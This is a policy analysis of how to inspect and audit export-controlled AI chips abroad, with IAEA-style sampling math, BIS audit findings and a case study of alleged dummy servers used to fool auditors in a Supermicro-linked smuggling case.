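Chips in a warehouse are not powered on, so they can't attest. The inspector has to count the cartons, compare their labels with the packing list and open some of them. To confirm that the chips inside are real, a technician can install a few in a test server, either one brought to the warehouse or one at a nearby data center. Putting a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each checked carton will save time on the next visit. The inspector should keep photographs of each seal, because smugglers could replace seals as well as labels.

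An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, usually because its users handle secret or sensitive data. The chips have power and can answer an attestation request, but only from inside the building. The inspector would need to bring the public keys on a laptop, and the site's security staff may refuse to let it in or back out. The inspector and the site should settle this before the visit. For example, the inspector could leave the laptop behind and take away a printed list of results. If security staff won't allow that either, the inspector will have to open servers.

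Air-gapping has one advantage for the inspector, which is that a server can't pass the inspector's question to a chip in another country if the site really has no outside connection.

### Following up and reporting

The inspector should give the operator the list of missing and unlisted serial numbers before leaving, while the freeze is still in force. If the operator says that a server is in another room or across town, the inspector can check that day. Explanations that depend on outsiders, such as a repair center, will take longer, so the inspector should set a deadline for them.

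Avellar recommends photographs that record the time and place, along with screenshots of the matching ledger entries. The final report should list the serial numbers the inspector verified, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the recommended next steps. She proposes that BIS keep these reports in an online database and use them when a license comes up for renewal.

BIS gives each of its own checks one of three ratings:

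- **Favorable:** the buyer is complying with the license and the export rules.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could establish what happened to the goods.

A buyer with an unfavorable or unverified rating should go on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines its next application more closely. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation. At the Malaysian site, where 90 chips remained unexplained, the rating would probably be "unverified" unless the inspector found evidence of diversion. The serial numbers in the report matter more than the rating, because the rating would not show that the inspector had confirmed more than 10,000 other chips.

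### Who should carry out the visit

BIS officers have the most authority. They can draw on intelligence, and a company that turns them away risks losing access to American goods. But there are few of them, and they may lack the skills a particular site requires. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a former BIS official who recalled that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin.

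The exporter's staff know the product, so they are better placed than most government officers to tell a real server from a replica, and they may already visit the site to maintain the equipment. The exporter can also refuse to repair or sell chips if the customer won't cooperate. However, it would be inspecting its own customer, and a bad result could reduce its future sales or draw attention to its own compliance. Avellar includes exporters among the parties that could carry out verification, but assigns on-site inspections only to BIS and accredited auditors.

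Outside auditors could supply more inspectors than BIS can hire, as long as they are independent of the companies they inspect. BIS would first have to start accrediting them. Auditors would also need export filings that the government keeps confidential, and Avellar suggests that BIS could share these through a secure platform.

Once accreditation exists, auditors could do most of the routine counting, with an engineer from the exporter helping to identify parts. BIS could then reserve its officers for sites where something already looks wrong. Avellar similarly sees physical visits as a tool for high-risk exports, because the visits cost too much to be routine.

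### Inspecting by video or by mail

Avellar describes three ways to check chips without traveling to them. She rates each for how hard it would be to evade and how much access it needs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Invasive | Established |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
| Directed video walk-through | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
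| Mail-in inspection | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |

*Avellar's ratings, which reflect judgment and not testing.*

**Fixed cameras** film the racks continuously. Nuclear inspectors use cameras in sealed housings to monitor nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For a data center, Avellar wants each camera to hold a cryptographic certificate that proves which device produced the footage, and to be in view of at least one other camera. Laser scanners could add a second record of any movement. The equipment may be hard to buy, because the cameras nuclear inspectors use are not on the commercial market, and Avellar could not confirm that the one ordinary model that seemed suitable records its location or the time.

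Cameras are most useful after an inspector has done a physical inventory, because they can show that nobody has removed a rack but not what was inside it to begin with.

**In a video walk-through**, an employee carries a camera around the site while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial numbers of several chips. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar advises auditors to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code they have just received. She would also require the camera to sign its footage with the time and location. These checks make faking harder, but the auditor still can't handle the hardware, and a real video of a dummy server would pass most of them. Asking the employee to run device attestation during the call would help.

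**In a mail-in inspection**, BIS picks chips at random by serial number and tells the owner to send them to an American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check the chips and send them back. Avellar takes the idea from a paper by CNAS (2023). Mail-in inspections require a central registry to pick chips from, and secure storage and trained staff at each post, so she suggests starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

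Avellar expects little disruption because data centers replace failed chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Other sites may well replace more. Avellar may be underestimating the inconvenience, though, since removing one chip from an eight-chip server normally means shutting down all eight. BIS could lend a replacement while it has the chip, but it would first have to buy spares.

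The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. It makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out, since an owner could fly a chip from Hong Kong to Singapore in about four hours. Avellar's suggestion that owners use a major courier is therefore important, because the courier's record would show where it collected the package. The staff who receive a chip also need to power it on, or a replica with the right serial number could fool them. Given these gaps and the lack of any trial, her "high" rating for mail-in inspection seems generous. Mail-in inspection could still be a cheap way to decide which sites to visit.

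### How well BIS's own checks have worked

Two audits published in 2026 show what happens to the results of government visits. The auditors reviewed records and did not reinspect any goods, so neither audit tested whether officers at a site could spot diversion.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Companies made about 9.3 million exports to the two places over the same period. The audit describes the share checked each year as less than 1 percent, but its figures work out to about 0.007 percent, or one export in every 14,600.

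That comparison makes the coverage look worse than it is. In its reply to the May audit, BIS argued that most American exports are outside its authority and that many others pose little risk. Officers could have checked a much higher share of chip shipments, but the auditors did not report that figure.

The follow-up failures are harder to excuse. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the bureau's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. The 23 involved goods worth about $1.75 million, whose descriptions are withheld from the public version of the audit. Specialists had missed the deadline for sending the results of the other 76 to a supervisor, which is ten days after a favorable result and five days after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more.

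Because of these delays, specialists failed to start a preliminary investigation in five cases and failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list in 13. A company left off the list could have applied for another license without the extra scrutiny it should have received. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the auditors, because the case system sends no reminders and supervisors have to look through the files one by one. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

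The May audit found similar problems in checks aimed at stopping goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. Officers carried out 676 such checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the nearly 20 percent that were not favorable as evidence that the checks work. The results show that officers can find problems, but BIS chose these targets because they looked risky, so the figure is a poor guide to buyers in general.

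The auditors reviewed 157 of the checks, including every unfavorable and unverified one. In 111 of them, specialists had left shipping records or evidence from the visit out of the case system. They later found documents for 79 but could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors had sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers.

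Follow-up was slow here too. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to a preliminary investigation. Only 26 of the 94 unverified checks led to a prompt entry on the watch list, while 15 led to no entry and one entry took 706 days. BIS attributed the delays to the workload created by new sanctions against Russia. It agreed to write better procedures but refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

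The audits suggest that hiring more inspectors would not be enough for chip inventories. A careful count does little good if the result stays in an officer's email while the same buyer orders more servers. Whoever runs the inventories will need a system that flags overdue visits, keeps the evidence with the report and delays new shipments until someone has dealt with a bad result.

### Officers, visits and money

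BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad for several years, and in 2024 they were based in nine countries or territories. Where no officer is within reach, BIS sends two agents from the United States, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week, or about five a day. That gives them enough time to find out whether a small company exists and has its machine tool, but not to count 10,000 chips.

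The number of checks has risen. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) reports more than 1,400 in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the 1,840. If there were still 11 officers, each made an average of about 147 checks that year, or about three a week.

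In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS head Kessler (2026) said that the administration wanted to increase the number of the bureau's enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. For fiscal year 2027, the administration also asked Congress to raise the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and its enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The $450 million request for BIS as a whole would nearly double its 2026 budget of $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

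Congress may not provide all the funding that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requests. For 2026, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, about $68 million more than the bureau received. How many people BIS needs is also unclear, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Warren's letter says that the Commerce Department as a whole has lost about 20 percent of its staff, but she was still asking how many people had left BIS.

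The Chip Security Act would add little capacity for visits, because the ten extra employees and $12 million in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate are for office work. The money averages $240,000 a year per employee, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

As a rough estimate, suppose that two officers need a week for each data center and can travel for 45 weeks a year. All 25 officials now abroad could then inventory around 550 sites a year if they did no other kind of check. At the budget office's average of $240,000 per officer per year, the two officers' time would cost about $10,700 per site before travel. That is small compared with the value of the chips, since 10,000 of them would be worth $350 million at the price IAPS assumed in 2023. Finding enough trained people and getting them into the data centers will probably be harder than paying for them.

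## Deciding how many chips to check and how often

Few visits will be long enough to identify all 10,000 chips at a large data center, so inspectors have to check a sample. The sample size depends on how many missing chips they want to be able to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has faced the same problem since its first inspection in 1962. Its inspectors compare drums of uranium and spent fuel with an operator's records, and their method needs few changes to work for chips.

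### The sample-size formula

Suppose the ledger lists 10,000 chips and 50 of them are missing. An inspector picks 1,000 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 90 percent chance of not being in the sample. The inspector finds nothing wrong only if none of the 50 are in the sample, and the chance of that is about 0.9 to the 50th power, or half a percent.

More generally, let N be the number of chips listed, d the number missing and n the number checked. The chance of finding none of the missing chips is about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspector decides how large a chance of failure to accept, calls it β, and solves for n:

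n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The detection probability is 1 − β, so an inspector who wants a 95 percent chance of detection sets β at 0.05. For 50 missing chips, 0.05^(1/50) is about 0.9418. Subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 10,000 gives 582 checks, after rounding up.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 46 | 60 |
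| 50 | 138 | 451 | 582 |
| 8 (one typical server) | 830 | 2,502 | 3,124 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

The IAEA (2022) gives this formula in its safeguards glossary, where the usual low, medium and high settings are 20, 50 and 90 percent. The formula is an approximation because each chip the inspector draws slightly changes the odds for the next. The exact method divides the number of possible samples that contain no missing chip by the number of all possible samples. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the formula gives at most three more checks than the exact method, so the error is small and leads to too many checks rather than too few.

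A small diversion takes many more checks to find than a large one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which analyzes audits of confidential records, shows that checking a tenth of the items catches at least one of 50 bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but catches a single bad item only 10 percent of the time. The size of the site has little effect if the same share of chips is missing. When 5 percent are missing, 60 random checks are very likely to reveal it, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

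Sixty checks with no problems are good evidence that fewer than about 500 chips are missing, but they do not prove that every chip is present. If 50 were missing, 60 checks would still find no problems about three times in four.

### Choosing the number of missing chips to look for

Nuclear inspectors start from the amount of material that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what someone might need for a bomb. An IAEA (1982) manual gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium, where inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. Someone would have to empty 75 items to take that much, and the manual's formula gives 470 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss.

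Nobody has set an equivalent amount for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data center able to train a leading AI model needs so many chips that inspectors would not have to check every chip or seller. This argument is reasonable for someone who takes thousands of chips from one place, but weaker for smugglers who buy small lots from many resellers, since no single lot would look important.

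The reporting threshold that CNAS proposed, 100 items in three months, could be a starting point for deciding how large a loss inspections should detect. If 100 chips are missing from a site of 10,000, inspectors need to check 296 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. They need nearly twice as many checks if 50 are missing, and more than ten times as many if only a single server's eight chips are missing. Aiming to detect a loss of 50 to 100 chips seems sensible for a routine visit.

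The inspector also has to allow for innocent discrepancies. At the hypothetical Malaysian data center, 128 of 10,224 expected chips were missing, but 38 of those had good explanations. A sample of 237 would probably include at least one missing chip, but that chip might be at the repair center. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 90 suspicious chips, the inspector would need to sample 335. Someone has to follow up every discrepancy in the sample, because one that looks like late paperwork may be the only sign of a theft. IAEA inspectors calculate a further sample when they find a defect, and a chip inspector should allow time to do the same.

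### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the inspector chooses the chips at random. The inspector should draw the numbers after receiving the dated ledger, using a device that the operator doesn't control. The sample isn't random if staff can suggest a convenient rack. Checking every twentieth server is quicker, but an employee who works out the pattern can predict which servers the inspector will check next. If the operator can't produce a chosen chip, or nobody can find the key to its rack, the inspector should record a failure rather than pick another chip.

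The ledger must also be complete. A chip missing from the ledger can't be selected from it, so the inspector should take a second sample by choosing servers at random on the floor and looking them up in the ledger. Neither sample can reveal a building that the operator never declared. Avellar notes that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to adjust its inspections based on everything it knew about a country.

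The last assumption is that the inspector always recognizes a missing or fake chip. An inspector who recognizes only half of the fakes needs about twice as many checks. With 50 fakes among 10,000 chips, for example, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 1,160 checks instead of 582. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on searching satellites for nuclear warheads, shows that for small samples, the share of items checked and the chance of recognizing a bad one affect detection only through their product. With eight fakes and a recognition rate below about 31 percent, even checking every chip would not give a 95 percent chance of detection.

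That calculation assumes that each failure to spot a fake is independent of the others, which is optimistic. Fifty fakes from the same workshop will probably all carry the same convincing label. If that label fools the inspector once, it will fool the inspector every time, so the inspector needs a better way to check each chip, not a larger sample.

### Chips grouped in servers

Smugglers may remove whole servers or take single chips out of many servers, and the best sample for one is poor for the other.

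Suppose an inspector at a site with 1,250 eight-chip servers has time for about 580 chip checks, and chooses 73 servers and checks all eight chips in each, for a total of 584. The probability of detecting a theft is about 95 percent if someone has taken one chip from each of 50 servers, but only 30 percent if someone has taken six whole servers, or 48 chips. In the second case, the 584 chip checks are equivalent to only 73, because all eight chips in a stolen server disappear together.

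If six of the 1,250 servers are missing, the inspector has to look for 492 to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that any are gone. If only one is missing, the inspector has to look for 1,188, and it is simpler to count them all. Sampling individual chips wouldn't help, because the 3,124 chips that the formula requires would be scattered over about 1,190 servers.

A better plan combines two checks. The inspector reads the label on every server to check that none is missing, which takes about 21 hours. The inspector also opens 73 servers chosen at random to look for missing chips, which takes about 37 hours at half an hour each. Nuclear inspectors use the same idea. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start with the standard formula for a quick check and add smaller samples with more sensitive instruments. Smaller samples can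 be enough because a thief who takes a little from each item has to tamper with many items.

The combined plan is weak against complete dummy servers with convincing labels, which only the slower check would expose. If 62 of the 1,250 servers were dummies, the inspector would have to open 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If only six were dummies, the inspector would have to open 492, which would take about 246 hours. Device attestation is a much more practical way to run that many strong checks, if the chips support it.

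Inspectors can't make up for opening too few servers by reading more labels. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compared three instruments for checking used reactor fuel. The quickest takes about three seconds per fuel assembly but can detect only that all the fuel in it is gone. The slowest takes about seven minutes and can detect one missing fuel pin. In a pond with 2,000 assemblies, using the slowest instrument on 20 and the quickest on the rest gave about a 3 percent chance of detecting the hardest diversion to find.

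Good coverage can also take more time than inspectors have. For a pond with 2,500 assemblies, Krieger and colleagues calculated that 90 percent detection would take 379 checks with the slow instrument and 715 with the other two. They estimated that this would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which they called unrealistic. A chip inspector may also have to accept a lower detection probability, and the visit report should then state that probability.

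### When inspectors visit only some sites

Suppose 100 data centers hold 10,000 chips each, all the diversion is at one of the 100, and inspectors visit ten at random. They have at most a 10 percent chance of detecting the diversion, even if they check every chip at the sites they visit. If they instead check a sample large enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting diversion at a site where it occurred, their overall chance is 9.5 percent. To raise the overall chance to 95 percent, they would have to visit at least 95 sites.

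If five sites are diverting chips, ten random visits have about a 42 percent chance of including at least one of them. If ten sites are, the chance rises to about 67 percent. Diversion is therefore hardest to catch when only one operator among many is corrupt.

In theory, checking a few chips at every site is better than checking many chips at a few sites. If inspectors checked 60 chips at each of the 100 sites, or 6,000 in all, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a diversion of 500 chips from one site. If they instead checked 600 chips at each of ten sites, they would almost certainly detect the diversion at the right site, but they would have only a 10 percent chance of visiting it.

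Splitting the theft among several sites would not help the smugglers against the wider plan. According to the 1982 IAEA manual, if inspectors sample every group of items heavily enough to detect the theft of the whole target amount from that group alone, the overall detection probability stays at the chosen level however the diverter divides the theft. In the manual's example of a plant with seven groups, the detection probability was between 95 and 96 percent for each of three ways of dividing 1,500 kilograms of uranium among them.

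The manual then treats the problem as a game. The diverter picks the items least likely to lead to detection, and the inspector picks the samples that maximize the chance of detection against the diverter's best choice. This gave almost the same sample sizes, such as 479 instead of 470 for the largest group of material. The chance of detection can fall slightly when inspectors mix instruments of different strength. In an example from Krieger and colleagues, two plans that each had a 90 percent chance of detection alone had only an 88 percent chance together against a diverter who took some fuel from each group.

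Sampling every site is hard mainly because of travel. Checking 60 labels takes about an hour, but inspectors still have to arrange each visit and get there. Mail-in inspection avoids the travel because BIS could draw serial numbers from all the sites at once. If 500 of a million registered chips were missing, 1,000 random requests would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them. Ten full site visits would be far less likely to catch a single diverting site, though mail-in inspection has this advantage only if the owner can't get a substitute before the deadline.

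### How often to visit

A smuggler who knows that inspectors come every 30 June can ship the servers out on 1 July and have almost a year before the next inspection, which may also be enough time to arrange replacements.

Unannounced visits at random times remove that advantage. If inspectors have a 1-in-365 chance of arriving on any given day, they make one visit a year on average. The chance that they don't visit for 90 days in a row is 364/365 raised to the 90th power, or about 78 percent. That leaves about a 22 percent chance of a visit within 90 days of a diversion.

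If smugglers acted on random days, a fixed annual visit would follow within 90 days about 25 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 22 percent for randomly timed visits. But smugglers can predict a fixed visit and act just after it, which reduces the 25 percent to zero. They can't do this with random visits, because a visit yesterday doesn't make one tomorrow any less likely.

| Average random visits a year | Chance of a visit within 90 days | Chance within a year |
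|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 4 | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 95% | over 99% |

These are the chances that an inspector visits. The chance of catching a diversion is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the sample reveals the diversion. If visits happen at random, once a year on average, and each has a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, the chance of catching one within 90 days is about 21 percent.

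Monthly visits would be affordable at only a few sites. Inspectors could visit more often by checking fewer chips each time. If 50 chips are missing, a visit that checks a fresh random sample of 138 chips has a 50 percent chance of detecting the loss, and four such visits have about a 94 percent chance. The four visits take 552 checks in total, slightly fewer than the 582 needed to reach 95 percent in one visit, and are likely to reveal the loss earlier, but they require three more trips.

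If visits were purely random and averaged one a year, more than a third of sites would get no visit in a given year, and unresolved paperwork would pile up. It makes sense to keep a scheduled annual inventory for the full count and add shorter random visits in between.

The IAEA combines the two in a similar way. Its standard agreement allows it to make some of its routine inspections without notice, as a supplement to the others. At plants that make nuclear fuel, it uses random inspections at short notice. The operator regularly files operating data in what the agency calls a mailbox, so inspectors can compare the plant with records submitted before the operator knew they were coming. Data centers could file changes to their chip ledgers the same way, perhaps every day.

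### Counting linked sites at the same time

If inspectors visit an owner's two data centers a month apart, the owner could move the same 50 servers from one to the other and have them counted twice. The IAEA calls this borrowing and counters it by inspecting linked facilities simultaneously or within a short period.

For chips, inspectors should link sites that could exchange servers within the notice period. These sites may share an owner or a repair company, or they may be a short drive apart and use the same server model. The inspectors should freeze movements at all of them at the same hour, then give each site its own list of serial numbers to produce. If they don't have enough people for full counts at every site, they can send one person to each of the other sites to watch the loading dock and check a small sample.

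Borrowing servers works best against inspectors who only count them. If inspectors also check serial numbers, the operator has to relabel each borrowed server, and device attestation would still reveal the wrong keys. Where every chip can attest, inspectors could save simultaneous counts for sites that already look suspicious. At fuel plants, the IAEA sometimes replaces simultaneous inspections with random ones at short notice, which leave operators less time to move material.

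### "Periodic" inspections and surprise

On-site audits and inventories are one of the methods Commerce could choose under the Chip Security Act. In a post on 18 November 2026, Rehman objects that the Act describes them only as "periodic" and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the operator can move incriminating objects off the site before the inspectors arrive.

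The criticism is right that the clause doesn't require random visits, although, as Rehman accepts, "periodic" doesn't rule them out. An exporter could comply with a visit on the same date every year, unless Commerce's regulations required more.

Rehman's reason applies less well to chips. When smugglers have sent chips to China, the evidence against the operator is that the chips are missing, and hiding that requires bringing in borrowed servers or fakes. Advance notice helps the operator do either, but it doesn't help much if the inspector chooses chips at random after arriving and uses attestation to identify them. Surprise matters most where inspectors rely on labels and counts. It also matters when a site holds chips it shouldn't have, such as servers stored for a smuggler to collect, because the operator could easily move them.

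Rehman also points to nuclear inspections as a model, but notes that they combine random visits with scheduled ones. The IAEA's practice supports that mixture rather than making every visit a surprise.

An inspector who arrives with no notice at all could wait all day without reaching the chips. BIS needs the host country's consent, and some governments will want to send an official along. A data center has high-voltage equipment and heavy servers, so visitors need an escort and someone qualified to open the racks. The company that owns the chips may rent space in another company's building, and the racks may be in a locked cage that belongs to a customer.

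Preparation would remove most of the obstacles to short-notice visits. A license condition or sales contract that admits inspectors can also allow a set number of these visits a year without specifying dates. BIS can send the host government a list of inspectors to clear in advance. The operator can keep a qualified escort on call and make sure its agreements with landlords and customers allow inspectors to enter.

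The IAEA has reached a comparable arrangement at some uranium enrichment plants, which are more sensitive. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protect the technology from view. A cloud company could similarly cover screens and keep inspectors away from customers' data while letting them read serial numbers.

A notice period of about 24 hours would be a reasonable compromise for most sites. An operator could perhaps borrow six servers in that time, but it would struggle to bring in and install 60. Avellar suggests choosing between scheduled and unannounced inspections according to a site's risk and compliance history, so a site with a good record could have more notice. Commerce could put all this into its regulations without changing the word "periodic", for example by requiring one scheduled inventory a year and making every site subject to random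 visits at a day's notice.

### Giving riskier sites more attention

Visiting a new reseller that has already reported several lost servers is a better use of an inspector's week than visiting an established company with ten years of clean counts. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a paper on security checks, describes how inspectors can select items at random while using what they know about each one to set its chance of selection.

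A weighted lottery would do this for data centers. Suppose BIS can make 20 visits a year to 100 sites and considers ten of them risky. It gives each risky site nine tickets and each of the others one, for a total of 180, and draws a ticket for each visit. It then puts the ticket back into the draw so that operators can't relax after an inspection.

| | Equal chances | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
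| Chance that a risky site gets a visit within a year | 18% | 64% |
| Chance that any other site does | 18% | 11% |

If four-fifths of diversion took place at the risky sites, the lottery would give a diverting site about a 53 percent chance of being inspected within the year, compared with 18 percent under equal chances. If smugglers worked out which sites BIS considered safe and moved all their business there, the figure would drop to 11 percent. That is worse than under equal chances, but it would be zero if BIS visited only the risky sites. BIS should therefore keep the number of tickets secret and change it as it learns more.

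A site should get more tickets if its repairs rise suddenly, its ownership changes or it postpones a visit. Location software could give another warning. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that can locate processors for government audits. If a site's chips stopped reporting their location, BIS could send someone without waiting for the lottery.

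BIS should also reserve a few visits for sites chosen at random, with every site equally likely to be picked. Estimates of chip smuggling currently depend on a guess about what share of it is detected, and visits to suspicious sites can't improve that guess because those sites aren't typical. Random visits could, but it would take many of them. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong at 30 randomly chosen sites, diversion could still be occurring at nearly one site in ten.

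## How on-site checks have been deceived and what they missed

Sampling works only if inspectors can recognize a fake server and are allowed to open the boxes. Two recent cases suggest that either condition can easily fail. Prosecutors say smugglers showed thousands of dummy servers to a manufacturer's auditors in 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia's staff saw at its data centers. One defendant in the dummy-server case has pleaded guilty, but courts have tested little of the other evidence.

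### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people who worked for it.

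The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. After Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China without a license. According to the same document, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

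Supermicro's auditors came to look for the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse.

Some of the same replicas were later used in a Commerce Department inspection. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, says this was a post-shipment verification in December 2025. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to them and their boxes, and repacked them in Supermicro's own boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian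 Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit.

If the numbers on the stickers matched Supermicro's sales records, an inspector could have checked every one and found nothing wrong. Trying to switch the servers on would have been a much better test. If only half the servers in the warehouse were dummies, an inspector who picked five at random would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one dummy, and could have tested all five in an afternoon.

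The warehouse was also a warning sign, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI servers normally wants to run them. A server with eight chips costs roughly $300,000 and draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so $2.5 billion buys about 8,000 servers, which need about 80 megawatts. That is far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. The defendants seem to have expected questions about this. According to Nonpro Archive, the indictment says Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. An auditor could have checked the leases by calling the landlord and the electricity company.

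The Justice Department did not say in its release what first exposed the scheme, or whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. The indictment came about three months after the inspection, so investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer visited.

### How the seller's own checks failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and of arranging for a "friendly" auditor.

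One auditor apparently never saw the servers in person. According to the indictment, which KEYT quotes, the auditor was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. The audit therefore relied on images from one of the alleged smugglers. Even a live video walk-through would have been a better check.

If the allegations are true, the employees who stopped the shipments had identified the right customer, but a co-founder and a senior sales manager were working against them. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that the scheme was sophisticated and that the compliance function apparently did not detect it, which seems harsh on those employees.

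Fortune (2025) cites a December 2024 report in The Information that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had their servers. If that report is right, Supermicro also had an outside warning several months before the $510 million in shipments.

Supermicro later hired a law firm and a forensic accounting consultant to investigate, and released the results in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that the investigators found no evidence that any current senior manager had known of the alleged scheme. Supermicro said its compliance staff had acted in good faith, and it dismissed several people from sales, technical support and business development. These findings come from a review the company commissioned, not from a court. If the absent auditor was on Supermicro's compliance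 staff, the statement about good faith is hard to reconcile with the indictment.

### Where the server case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. His plea does not prove the charges against the other two men. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

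Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved the start of his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang had not appeared in court as of October. Supermicro is not a defendant.

Prosecutors in Taiwan brought their own case in August 2026, indicting nine people accused of helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the charges are proven, inspectors can't treat a document from the chip designer or server maker as independent evidence without asking who produced it.

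### The gap in Megaspeed's chips

The Megaspeed dispute is over how many chips the company should have and where the rest are. No dummies have been reported in that case.

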